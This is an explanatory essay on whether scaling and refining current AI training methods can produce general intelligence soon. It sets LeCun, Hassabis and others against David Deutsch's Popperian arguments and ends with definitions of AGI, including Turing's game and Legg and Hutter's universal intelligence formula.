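# Whether improving current AI methods can produce general intelligence, and the case for doubting that it is near

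## The question and the methods it concerns

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability, though definitions differ. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks that companies train first on text and then on tasks with checkable answers. These systems have improved quickly for several years. Researchers disagree about whether further improvements to these methods will produce AGI, and whether it is only a few years away.

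In November 2026, Elon Musk and Yann LeCun disagreed publicly about how capable AI had become. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He produced it with the company's model Claude, and according to Tesla Mag's *« La superintelligence arrive »* (2026), it passed machine checking within a day. On 22 November Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, responded on X: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*). Superintelligence means ability well beyond that of any human, and the singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI leaves human intelligence far behind. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in late 2025 to found the company AMI Labs, answered within hours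 in a post reproduced by NDTV (2026). He pointed out that no car yet drives itself in all conditions ("level 5" autonomy), although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and the car companies have billions of hours of driving data. One user replied that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training.

Musk and LeCun disagree about how much a success like this proof indicates about everything else people can do. In Seoul a month earlier, LeCun had granted that language models do very well at mathematics and programming, as IT之家 (2026) reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*. But a system can prove a theorem and still be unable to learn to drive. LeCun had already made the driving comparison against Musk in April 2024, in remarks that appear in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk*. Judging how much such a success indicates requires knowing how developers make these systems.

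### How developers make and run a current system

A small problem can illustrate the process, such as finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. The answer, 89 × 97, takes some work to find but only one multiplication to check.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers run enormous quantities of text through a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At each point the network outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. The training program computes the error as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the piece that actually came next. The error is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if *p* was one in a hundred. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and repeats this across trillions of pieces.

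Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues, in an article by Musser, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that predicting the next word is a special task, because doing it well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. The training text includes pages about factoring, so the network learns roughly what a factorisation looks like. Straight out of pretraining, though, it might well answer 87 × 99, whose product is about the right size and ends in the right digit but is wrong by 20. Pretraining favours text that resembles the training data, and a plausible wrong answer can resemble it closely.

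In reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, success means reaching a right answer. The network might make eight attempts at the problem, each with its working, and an ordinary program checks each answer by multiplying its two numbers. If two attempts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. In one common scheme, the training program makes every step of the two successful attempts more probable, in proportion to the 0.75 by which their reward exceeds the average. It makes every step of the six failures less probable, in proportion to the 0.25 by which theirs falls short. Over many thousands of problems, and without anyone having to supply the working, the network becomes more likely to use methods that tend to end in right answers, such as dividing by one prime after another or multiplying out the result before giving it.

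This scheme needs a program that can check answers, which is one reason mathematics and programming have gained so much from it. It also needs a network that already succeeds sometimes, because if all eight attempts fail, every margin is zero and the weights don't change. The two stages of training therefore depend on each other. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, similarly says in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that better pretraining makes the later steps easier, because the model starts out more capable and needs fewer mistakes to learn.

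Developers can also leave a model's weights unchanged and have it do more work on each question. A network uses a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it outputs, so longer working means more computation, and each line of working becomes input for the next. To factor 8,633, for example, a model can divide by successive primes, which reaches 89 on the twenty-fourth try. A shorter route is to notice that 93² is 8,649, which exceeds 8,633 by 16, or 4², so the number equals (93 − 4)(93 + 4). With a page for working, a model can follow either route, drop a wrong turn and check the product at the end, which it has no room to do if it must answer at once. Reasoning models, which date from 2024, are systems that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to use long working in this way.

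The remaining additions are outside the network. Developers connect the model to other software, so that it can write a three-line program to test divisors, have a computer run it, and read the result. They also give it files to use as memory. If the model saves a note that 8,633 = 89 × 97, it doesn't have to repeat the work next week, because the software puts the note back into its input. The note is not stored in the weights. For a much longer number, developers might run several copies of the model as a team of agents, with each searching a different range of divisors and another checking the results. Developers do train models to use these additions well, but the additions themselves change only what the model has to work with.

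"Improving current methods" usually means using larger networks, more data, more tasks with checkable answers, longer working time and better software around the model, all at once. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that he saw plenty of room for improvement in pretraining, later training and the "thinking" stage. A model's weights don't change as people use it, and he said that nobody had yet worked out how to make a model in use keep changing with experience.

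### Three claims that people run together

Statements about AGI often combine claims that need separate support:

- The possibility claim: a machine can have general intelligence at all.
- The sufficiency claim: iterative improvement of current methods (more computing power, more data and many engineering changes, without a new basic principle) is enough to reach AGI.
- The near-term claim: AGI will arrive within a few years, by whatever method.

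Someone could accept the sufficiency claim but reject the near-term claim, believing that steady improvement will produce general intelligence in forty years. The reverse is also coherent, since somebody might find a missing principle next year.

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, accepts only the claim that AGI is possible. In an essay published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argued that AGI must be possible because the brain is a physical object, and a general-purpose computer can in principle emulate any physical object, given enough time and memory. He also wrote that the field had made no progress towards AGI in six decades.

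Deutsch also objects to the method. In the 2012 essay he called it futile to think of an AGI as a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) develops the objection. It argues that chess programs improved because programmers confined the search ever more tightly to a fixed goal, whereas a general intelligence must be able to change its goals. Deutsch concluded that the technique of setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it "will have to be dropped". The multiplication check on 8,633 is such an objective. A general intelligence in Deutsch's sense could decide that factoring is dull, or leave the exercise to ask why the trick with squares works.

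Deutsch sees no evidence that AGI will arrive soon, but he does not predict that it will arrive late. The summary of a talk by Deutsch and Siskin, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, records his view that AGI is inevitable, with no sign of its being imminent. In the 2012 essay he allows that a single idea may be all that is missing, and nobody can predict when someone will have that idea. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he has also accepted a test proposed by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. If a future model solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem, he would take this as convincing evidence of general intelligence.

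LeCun also accepts the possibility claim. In the 2024 remarks he said that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence. He rejects the sufficiency claim, though his wording has varied. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence "at all". Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that at a conference in June 2026 he allowed that better language models could be one path, though a slow one, and still called for new paradigms.

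LeCun's position on timing is softer still. At the June conference he ruled out only "next year". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, reports that in 2024 he estimated several years, if not a decade, with a chance of much longer. Several years is close to what some people mean by "near", so his view that the industry is taking the wrong approach does not put him among those who expect AGI late in the century.

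Hassabis shows the opposite combination of views. In the January interview he thought that AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs and was five to ten years away. A few months later he said 2030, give or take a year. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry who expects no AGI this decade, mocked the change in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026). By October Hassabis was saying two to three years, according to 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal interview. His doubt that current methods are enough dates from January, when his estimate was longer, so it is not certain that he held both views at full strength at once. The two views are consistent, though, because Google DeepMind, which he chairs, is searching for breakthroughs as well as scaling up its existing methods, and he may expect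 it to find them.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, comes closest to accepting all three claims, and Sarma and colleagues use him as their example of that view. Stuart Russell of Berkeley takes the prospect of AGI seriously and asks how people would keep power over it, but he told an interviewer in the Hindustan Times article *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away* that he had never believed the argument from scale.

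### Where improvement ends and a new principle begins

The sufficiency claim depends heavily on the words "without a new basic principle", but there is no agreed test for what counts as one. Sarma and colleagues write that those who think current methods suffice expect "incremental architectural improvements along the way", while the milder critics expect "targeted innovations", including improved architectures, to bridge the gap. The same change to a network could therefore support both views. Hassabis makes the distinction even less clear when he remarks that scaling up "also involves innovation".

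Memory, which is on his list of likely breakthroughs, could come from engineering or from something new. Better software for choosing which notes to show the model would be engineering. A network whose weights changed permanently after it had solved 8,633 once, with no loss of earlier skills, would probably count as something new, though a long series of small fixes to the training procedure might also produce it.

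Reasoning models are hard to classify as either an improvement to existing methods or a departure from them. They use the same kind of network as earlier language models, and training still adjusts its weights. Reinforcement learning is also older than large language models; DeepMind's AlphaZero used it to learn board games from scratch. But the training objective differs from that of pretraining. Pretraining favours what people would write, while reinforcement learning favours what turns out to be correct, including lines of working that no person wrote down. Each side can therefore cite reasoning models as support for its view.

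Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gives an optimistic account in Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'*. He describes continuous progress from December 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 began to excel at a mathematics competition for teenagers, to the Riemann proof two years later. In between, he says, researchers mostly filled in specialist knowledge and practical skills. An optimist could concede that reasoning training was a new principle and still argue that the field found and absorbed it quickly, and may do so again with another. But that argument supports only the claim that general intelligence is near. An optimist who makes it has given up the claim that improving current methods is enough, at least as people would have stated that claim in 2023.

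A sceptic can argue that pretraining alone was evidently not enough, that its advocates needed an idea from elsewhere, and that they may need several more. Russell holds a similar view. He considers the newer systems a real advance on simple language models but thinks several breakthroughs are still needed. LeCun gives the change less weight. In 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, he argues that written reasoning only helps a model find the text that sounds most like a good plan, and that tools and self-correction loops add abilities from outside without changing how the model learns.

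These two sceptical arguments are hard to reconcile. If reasoning training was a large enough change to show that pretraining had fallen short, it is odd to say that nothing important changed. LeCun's complaint also applies better to tools than to reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights and rewards an answer to 89 × 97 for being correct, regardless of how the working sounds. The complaint is stronger where no program can check what an action would lead to, as may be the case for driving in all conditions.

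The claim that current methods are sufficient can be tested only if "current methods" is defined in advance. Otherwise, its supporters can count any later success as a current method, and its critics can count the same success as a new principle. A cutoff date is crude but workable, so this report defines current methods as those of late 2026, which are prediction, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, long chains of reasoning, tools and memory files. Reasoning models therefore count as current, and their appearance in 2024 is evidence about how often the field comes up with something new. A network that learned lastingly from its own use would count as new. So would the "world models" that LeCun's company is building, if they work, because he wants them to learn by predicting the consequences of actions instead of the next word.

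## The argument that we have no theory of what produces general intelligence

LeCun can at least name what he thinks current methods lack. Deutsch has a more basic objection: nobody knows how people come up with new explanations, so nobody knows what an AGI developer should be trying to build. He makes the case in "Creative Blocks", the 2012 essay, and again in the 2019 chapter. Neither text numbers its premises, but together they amount to this:

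1. The laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to do anything a brain does, so AGI is possible.
2. People differ from other animals, and from existing programs, because they create new explanations.
3. People create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. They do not derive explanations from data.
4. Nobody can say how people make those guesses.
5. Nobody can therefore program an AGI, and progress in AI is not progress towards AGI.

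Deutsch and Siskin list the last clause almost word for word among the points of his talk. In the abridged essay from the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch goes further and says the whole problem belongs to philosophy, not to computer science or the study of the brain. He thought nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been in 1950.

The claim about physics is the least problematic. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a commentary on the essay, gives a shorter argument for it: brains think, so it seems natural that a machine could. Deutsch's longer argument adds that an ordinary computer would be enough, without special brain-like material. But his claim holds only "given enough time and memory", and the amount needed could in principle be more than anyone can provide. The other premises depend on a particular view of knowledge.

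### Knowledge as guesswork

Deutsch takes his view of knowledge from Karl Popper, a twentieth-century philosopher of science. Popper started from the logical point that observations can refute a theory but cannot prove it. For example, one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, however many white swans people have seen.

Observations alone cannot give us a theory, because any set of observations fits many theories. Someone who sees the numbers 1, 2, 4 may think that each is double the last, and expect 8. Someone else may think that the gaps grow by one, and expect 7. Both rules fit the three numbers. Popper held that a person has to guess a rule and then look for ways it might be wrong.

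Deutsch illustrates this with a calendar example, which appears in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong. He had seen thousands of times in a row that the year began with 19, yet he was not surprised when it began with 20. *Book Review*, a summary of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, uses the same example to argue against induction, the idea that people learn by assuming that the future will resemble the past. People knew on 31 December 1999 that the pattern was about to break because they knew how the calendar works.

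Deutsch holds that an explanation says why something happens, and that a good one is hard to alter without ruining it. A Greek myth explains winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter must spend part of each year in the underworld. The story would work just as well with anger in place of grief. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains winter, but that account is harder to alter because the same tilt implies that Australia has summer during the northern winter.

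Many AI researchers would answer that probability theory already covers learning of this kind. Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how far to raise or lower its confidence in each hypothesis when new evidence comes in. Deutsch replies that the rule can choose among guesses or fine-tune them but cannot produce a new one. He has in mind an early human who watches somebody cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. Suppose the watcher has two ideas, that the groove is decoration and that it is a container, and thinks them equally likely. Suppose also that kindling would turn up one time in ten with a container, and one time in a hundred with a decoration. Bayes' rule then gives

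P(container | kindling) = (0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.91.

The watcher is now fairly confident but wrong, because the other person is making a fire. Further updating can shift probability between decoration and container, but it can't add making a fire to the list of possibilities.

Deutsch thinks ordinary people create explanations too, not only people like Einstein. He thinks our ancestors used this ability for hundreds of thousands of years almost entirely to copy their elders, since copying a complicated skill means guessing what each step is for. Children also use it, and he writes that they could not have learned language without creative and critical thought.

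That last claim now looks wrong. Language models have become fluent through pretraining, so either pretraining involves something like guessing explanations, or fluent language does not require it. Deutsch could reply that people had already done the creative work by writing the trillions of words that developers train the models on, whereas a child hears far fewer words and has to guess far more. That is a fair reply, but in making it he would concede that a machine can acquire an ability he thought only explainers could have, if explainers have left enough examples. It would remain an open question how many other abilities a machine could acquire in the same way.

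### Whether explanations can come from data

Several participants in the LessWrong discussion think the calendar example is unfair to induction. A learner that has seen only the years 1990 to 1999 has no reason to expect anything but another year beginning with 19. If it has also seen 1900 to 1989, it can notice that when a 9 turns into a 0, the digit to its left goes up by one, which makes 2000 a plausible next year. One commenter argues that people do essentially this, but with far more experience, of which dates are a small part. On this view, Deutsch's argument works only against learners that look at one short list at a time.

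Another participant brings up Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from data. It considers every computer program that could have produced the observations and gives a program of length *L* bits a starting weight of 2^−*L*, so a program that is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Each new observation rules out the programs that predicted it wrongly, and the remaining programs make the next prediction. No computer can do this in full, because it would have to run infinitely many programs, some of which never stop. The participant says that people have built cut-down versions that work.

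This is a good answer to the claim that mathematics has nothing better to offer than "more of the same". It is less damaging to Popper's view, because Solomonoff's learner starts with every theory that a program can express and uses the data to eliminate most of them, rather than extracting theories from the data. This is guessing and criticism with all the guesses made in advance. Unlike the ideal learner, people can reach a good theory after considering very few.

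Participants in the discussion keep returning to this point. One says that creativity "is just search", and that experience with similar problems makes it faster, as when a chess grandmaster considers fewer moves than a beginner. Another objects that one could equally define sculpture as a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms. The number of possibilities supports the objection. There are about 10^143 strings of 100 letters and spaces, far more than the atoms in the observable universe, and most explanations in physics take more than 100 characters to write down. In the 2019 chapter, Deutsch grants that the quest for understanding is a search through a space of ideas too large to exhaust. He and his critics agree that it is a search, but disagree about whether engineers can make it efficient without first making a philosophical discovery.

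Deutsch has a separate argument that they cannot, based on specifications. A programmer can say exactly what a temperature converter should output. Nobody can do that for a program meant to explain dark matter, the unseen material that seems to hold galaxies together, because anyone who could list the acceptable explanations would already have them. But a specification can also be a test that answers must pass. The programmer in the factoring example could write a program to check that 8,633 is 89 × 97 without knowing those factors beforehand. A LessWrong commenter proposes the same approach for dark matter, with one program producing hypotheses and another testing them against the astronomical data.

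That works up to a point, but a formula can fit the data without explaining it. Nineteenth-century astronomers could not account for a small drift in the orbit of Mercury. In 1894 Asaph Hall found that he could match the drift by assuming that gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. His formula explained nothing, but a program that checked only the fit would have given it a perfect score. Einstein accounted for the same drift in 1915 with a new theory of what gravity is. A better checker could penalise odd constants, or test predictions about other things, such as the path of starlight passing the Sun, and Einstein's theory would then beat Hall's. But nobody has a checker that reliably selects good explanations in every field, and Deutsch thinks that there can't be one. He says that people revise their standards for a good explanation as they go along, because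 their objectives are ideas like any others.

His objection is therefore strongest against pretraining, which does fit a network to data. Reinforcement learning looks much more like Popper's picture, because the network makes attempts and a program rejects the failures. Popper called learning "the method of trial and the elimination of error", in a passage that Deutsch quotes. Deutsch would answer that the program doing the rejecting is fixed and comes from outside. A blog post titled *Aeon Magazine* (2014) reproduces his complaint that computer science still hopes to manufacture thought on "behaviourist lines", meaning that it treats a mind as a device that turns rewards and punishments into behaviour. The complaint fits reinforcement learning closely, but it is about who does the criticising and gives little support to the claim that machines cannot guess.

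### Whether builders need a theory first

Deutsch argues that because nobody can explain how people make their guesses, nobody can program a machine to do it. He is probably right that nobody can explain it; developers can't fully explain how a trained network reaches an answer either. But it doesn't follow that nobody can build a machine that makes such guesses, and four kinds of case count against the inference.

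Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, answered the essay within weeks in "The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet". He thought the sixty years of failure could be explained without the missing philosophy that Deutsch blamed: computers had been too weak, funders had given little money to general as opposed to specialised AI, and it is hard to make many complicated software components work together.

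Goertzel's point about hardware soon gained support. That same autumn Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a kind of neural network that LeCun had built in the 1980s. They had added some newer techniques and a large collection of labelled pictures, but two graphics cards sold for video games made the training feasible. Researchers who judged neural networks by their results in 1995 would have underestimated the idea, because the computers of the time were too slow for it.

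Deutsch can consistently accept all of this and say that recognising pictures is not creating explanations. But he can then no longer cite the field's slow progress as evidence for his diagnosis, because a field with weak computers would have failed whether or not its philosophy was sound. Goertzel also believed that builders need some idea of what they are building, not just hardware. He had a detailed design, OpenCog, which combined several kinds of reasoning and learning.

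The steam engine is the standard example of a machine that came before its theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and engineers built and improved steam engines for more than a century without knowing what heat was. Sadi Carnot published the first theory of what limits such engines in 1824, and physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850.

Early steam engineers did have some guidance. Seventeenth-century experiments had shown that the atmosphere has weight, and atmospheric pressure pushed Newcomen's piston down. More importantly, an engineer could measure how much water an engine lifted for each bushel of coal, change a valve, and measure again. Trial and error works well when results can be measured like this. Deutsch's best rejoinder is that there is no such measure for the creation of explanations, and that a developer who picks a measurable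 substitute will end up with a machine that is good at the substitute. The steam engine therefore supports optimism about mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, more than about everything else people do.

Deutsch compares trying to build an AGI out of rewards and punishments to trying to cure infectious diseases by balancing the bodily humours, the four fluids that doctors once blamed for illness. The history of medicine supports him only in part, because the first vaccine came before the theory that explained it. Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796 after noticing that milkmaids who caught cowpox seemed to escape smallpox. This was more than sixty years before Louis Pasteur and others established that germs cause disease. Vaccines against other diseases came in the 1880s, once researchers knew that they should look for a germ and weaken it.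 People found one remedy without a theory but needed the theory to get a general method, and the dispute about AI is also about generality.

Evolution is the hardest case for Deutsch's argument to explain, because it produced human minds without any theory. He had dismissed evolutionary algorithms, which copy, vary and select programs, because he thought selection would need a judge able to recognise thinking, and that judge would itself have to think. A LessWrong participant replies that evolution has already produced thinking minds once, without such a judge and without the goal of passing for human.

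Deutsch's own account of prehistory strengthens this reply. He argues that natural selection can have favoured the ability to innovate little or not at all, because hardly anyone innovated for hundreds of thousands of years. Instead, it favoured people who copied their culture faithfully. If so, selection for good imitation produced universal explainers as a by-product. Optimists hope for much the same from language models, which developers train to imitate human text.

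There are good rejoinders, and the most important concerns scale. Evolution ran for hundreds of millions of years on enormous numbers of animals. In a 2020 draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra put the computation in all those nervous systems at very roughly 10^41 operations. The largest training runs of 2025 used somewhere above 10^26, on the order of a hundred trillion times fewer. Evolution's success on Earth also doesn't show that it usually succeeds. Nobody would be here to ask the question if it had failed, so our existence is compatible with the odds having been terrible. Deutsch notes that our ancestors are the only known case of thought starting up anywhere. He also objects on moral grounds that repeating the process with a population of ape-like programs would create vast suffering if it worked, and might produce minds stuck in the same stagnant culture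 as early humans.

The reply about scale would be decisive only if developers had to repeat evolution's whole search from scratch. They do not, because they choose the network's design, start from text that people have already written, and calculate a correction to every weight, which is far more efficient than random mutation. Nobody knows how much this shortens the search.

Deutsch uses genetics to support his suggestion that a single idea may be all that is missing. Humans can explain and apes cannot, he argues, so the information responsible for that ability must be in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. Geneticists count about 35 million single-letter differences. At two bits per letter, that is about 9 megabytes, leaving aside insertions and deletions, and most of it has nothing to do with brains. But as a LessWrong commenter pointed out, if intelligence needs four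 ingredients and chimpanzees have three of them, the fourth may be tiny and still useless without the others. Machines may lack several things that chimpanzees have. Deutsch's argument only weakly supports the idea that a single insight would produce AGI, and it does not support the idea that AGI is far off.

Trained networks are the most direct evidence that developers can produce abilities they did not design. Deutsch extends his point about chess programs to AI in general, saying that every gain came from narrowing what a program can consider. Pretraining widened what a program can consider, and it produced a single network that could translate, write programs, summarise contracts and discuss whether chess is worth playing. Developers wrote no rules for these tasks. They specified a training procedure and discovered afterwards what the network could do.

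Deutsch's sympathisers answer that nobody specified the abilities, but people had already displayed them in the training text. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that language models remix their training data, and that the hope that a mind will appear in the weights resembles the old belief that maggots arise from meat. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make "remix" hard to maintain in its plain sense, because a proof of an open conjecture is not in anybody's training data.

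The sociologist of science Harry Collins makes a more careful version of the objection in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026), written days after OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries, including some that people never could, as long as they work in a closed space with fixed rules or clean data. His example of the limit is BACON, a program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion in the 1980s, but from data that already fitted them. Kepler had to work out which observations mattered and which were noise. Collins thinks scientists do this by belonging to a community that argues about it and coins new terms in the process.

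Machines can evidently produce something new, and Collins now asks whether they can do so where people have not yet agreed on what the problem is. That is a more defensible place to draw the limit than Deutsch's sympathisers chose, but the limit is still a claim about what machines will be able to do, and experience can overturn it. It does not show that developers must understand the ability before they can produce it.

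### What a theory would tell a forecaster

The strong form of Deutsch's argument therefore fails. He has not shown that people need a theory of general intelligence to build it, and engineers and evolution have both produced things before anyone could explain how they worked. A weaker form still holds, which is that without such a theory, nobody can say how close current methods are to general intelligence.

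Carnot's work on engines shows the kind of theory that is missing. He realised that the largest share of heat any engine can turn into work depends only on the temperatures between which it runs. In the modern form, with temperatures measured from absolute zero, this limit is 1 − *T*cold/*T*hot. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, it is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Newcomen's engines managed around 1% at best. With the formula, an engineer could work out how much room for improvement remained and that hotter steam would raise the limit, instead of knowing only that engines had been getting better.

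AI forecasters are in the second engineer's position. They have measurements and trends, including impressively regular scaling laws that relate a model's prediction error to its size and training. But they have no formula for what level of error, or what score on which test, amounts to general intelligence, and they can't tell whether current methods will reach it or level off below it. A trend can still be good evidence. Newcomen's successors would have been right to expect better engines in the next decade, but they would have had no basis for predicting when someone would build a perfect one.

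Popper made a related argument that nobody can predict the content of a future discovery, because anyone who could would already have made it. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had, we can't predict when someone will have it by extrapolating from past progress. But the argument doesn't show that a new idea is needed, so it has no force against someone who thinks that none is.

This argument applies to sceptics too, because someone who does not know what is missing cannot know that it is large. Deutsch's remark that there is no sign of AGI being imminent carries less weight than it seems to, since by his own account nobody has the theory needed to recognise such a sign. His view supports wide uncertainty about the date, including early dates, rather than confidence that AGI is decades away.

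### The quantum gravity test

Recognising an AGI might be easier than building one or predicting its arrival. Deutsch shares Turing's expectation that people will know an AGI when they see one, though he adds that this won't help anyone make one. The test he accepted from Sam Altman in September 2025 is a test of recognition.

The two men spoke on 24 September at an event at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer. According to Telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, which follows a Business Insider report, the publisher's head, Mathias Döpfner, asked Altman about his favourite book, which was *The Beginning of Infinity*, and surprised him by connecting Deutsch live from Oxford. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI ...* quotes the question Altman then put to Deutsch. He asked Deutsch to suppose that in a few years a model called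 GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics. The model could also tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on this one, but its output still looked like that of a language model. Altman asked whether that would be enough to convince him. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch answered, as SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports.

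Deutsch conceded more than he may appear to have. Altman's imaginary system, GPT-8, is a descendant of today's language models, and Deutsch did not ask how its developers had trained it or whether they understood what they had made. If GPT-8 were trained towards testable objectives and passed, he would be wrong that developers must drop that technique. He has in effect said what would prove him wrong, which makes his position more open to evidence than many statements on either side of this dispute.

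The condition about the story matters more to him than the physics. In later comments quoted by The Decoder, he says that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, and less about turning a prompt into an output. A physicist who solves quantum gravity has decided that the problem is worth years of effort. If a model solves it because a user typed "solve quantum gravity", the user made that choice.

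This half of the test would be awkward to apply. A language model has been trained on thousands of scientists' accounts of how they came to their problems, and it could write a convincing one about itself whether or not it was true. A judge would have to look at the record of what the system did before anyone mentioned quantum gravity, including which questions it took up unprompted, what it dropped and what made it change course. Developers could keep such a record, but they would also have to let the system choose its own work, which companies have commercial and safety reasons to avoid.

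The physics would also be hard to judge, because a theory of quantum gravity can't be checked as easily as the product of 89 and 97. The effects of quantum gravity should become strong at energies around 10^15 times higher than the largest particle collider can reach, so physicists can't simply run a decisive experiment. String theory and loop quantum gravity, the two best-known candidates, have not won general acceptance despite decades of work. A machine's theory could be elegant and free of contradictions and still remain unconfirmed. A correct new calculation about gravitons, the particles that would carry gravity in a quantum theory, would be easier to verify but would fall well short of what Altman described. Claims that an AI system has made progress on quantum gravity may therefore remain in dispute for years, even among physicists who agree on what it produced.

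Deutsch does not seem to have changed his general view since the exchange. The programme of the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* discussion series lists him as leading a session on 30 July 2026 titled "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence". That was before the mathematical proofs of the autumn, but they would meet only part of his condition, since people chose those famous problems long ago.

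Windows Central raises a different doubt about the test: a system might solve quantum gravity and still be poor at a wide range of other things. Deutsch has an answer, because he believes that anything that can explain one thing, in his sense, can explain anything a person can, given enough time and memory. That answer will not satisfy someone who uses "general intelligence" to mean a large collection of separate abilities, and who would want to see GPT-8 learn to drive as well.

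## What AGI means, and whether defining it is a philosophical question

Whether GPT-8 would also have to drive depends on what "general intelligence" means. Musser observes that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago but still lacks essential abilities that others require. Six definitions cover most of that range.

### Turing's game and a universal formula

Alan Turing began his 1950 paper on machine intelligence with the question "Can machines think?" but soon dropped it as too meaningless to deserve discussion. He replaced it with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing guessed that by about 2000 an average judge would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that when they told GPT-4.5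 to play a particular character, judges were right only 27% of the time.

*Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, reviews nine definitions of AGI. It concludes that Turing's game often shows how easy it is to fool people, but it keeps his idea of asking what a machine can do and setting aside whether it really thinks.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for a definition that would fit people, dogs, flies and chatbots alike. They reduced a long list of informal definitions to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then wrote this as a formula for the intelligence Υ of an agent π:

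Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A game, a puzzle or a job can all be environments.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
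- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of program halves it, as in Solomonoff's ideal learner.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent has two buttons and earns a reward whenever it presses a different one from last time, with the rewards halving as the game goes on. An agent that alternates collects nearly all the reward, one that presses at random gets about half, and one that sticks to a single button gets nothing. If the shortest program for this game took 20 bits, the game's weight would be about one in a million. If chess took 1,000 bits, its weight would be about 10^−301. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry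 Kasparov in 1997, can only play chess, so it scores almost nothing. Legg and Hutter calculate that a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher.

Nobody can compute Υ, because it depends on K(μ). To find K(μ), one would have to know whether any shorter program also describes μ, but some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones. Legg and Hutter accept this because they were offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence as one with no pattern that any program could exploit. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a fixed list of checks, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed. A practical test can only estimate Υ, as *An Approximation of the Universal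 Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) does by trying agents on a random sample of programs.

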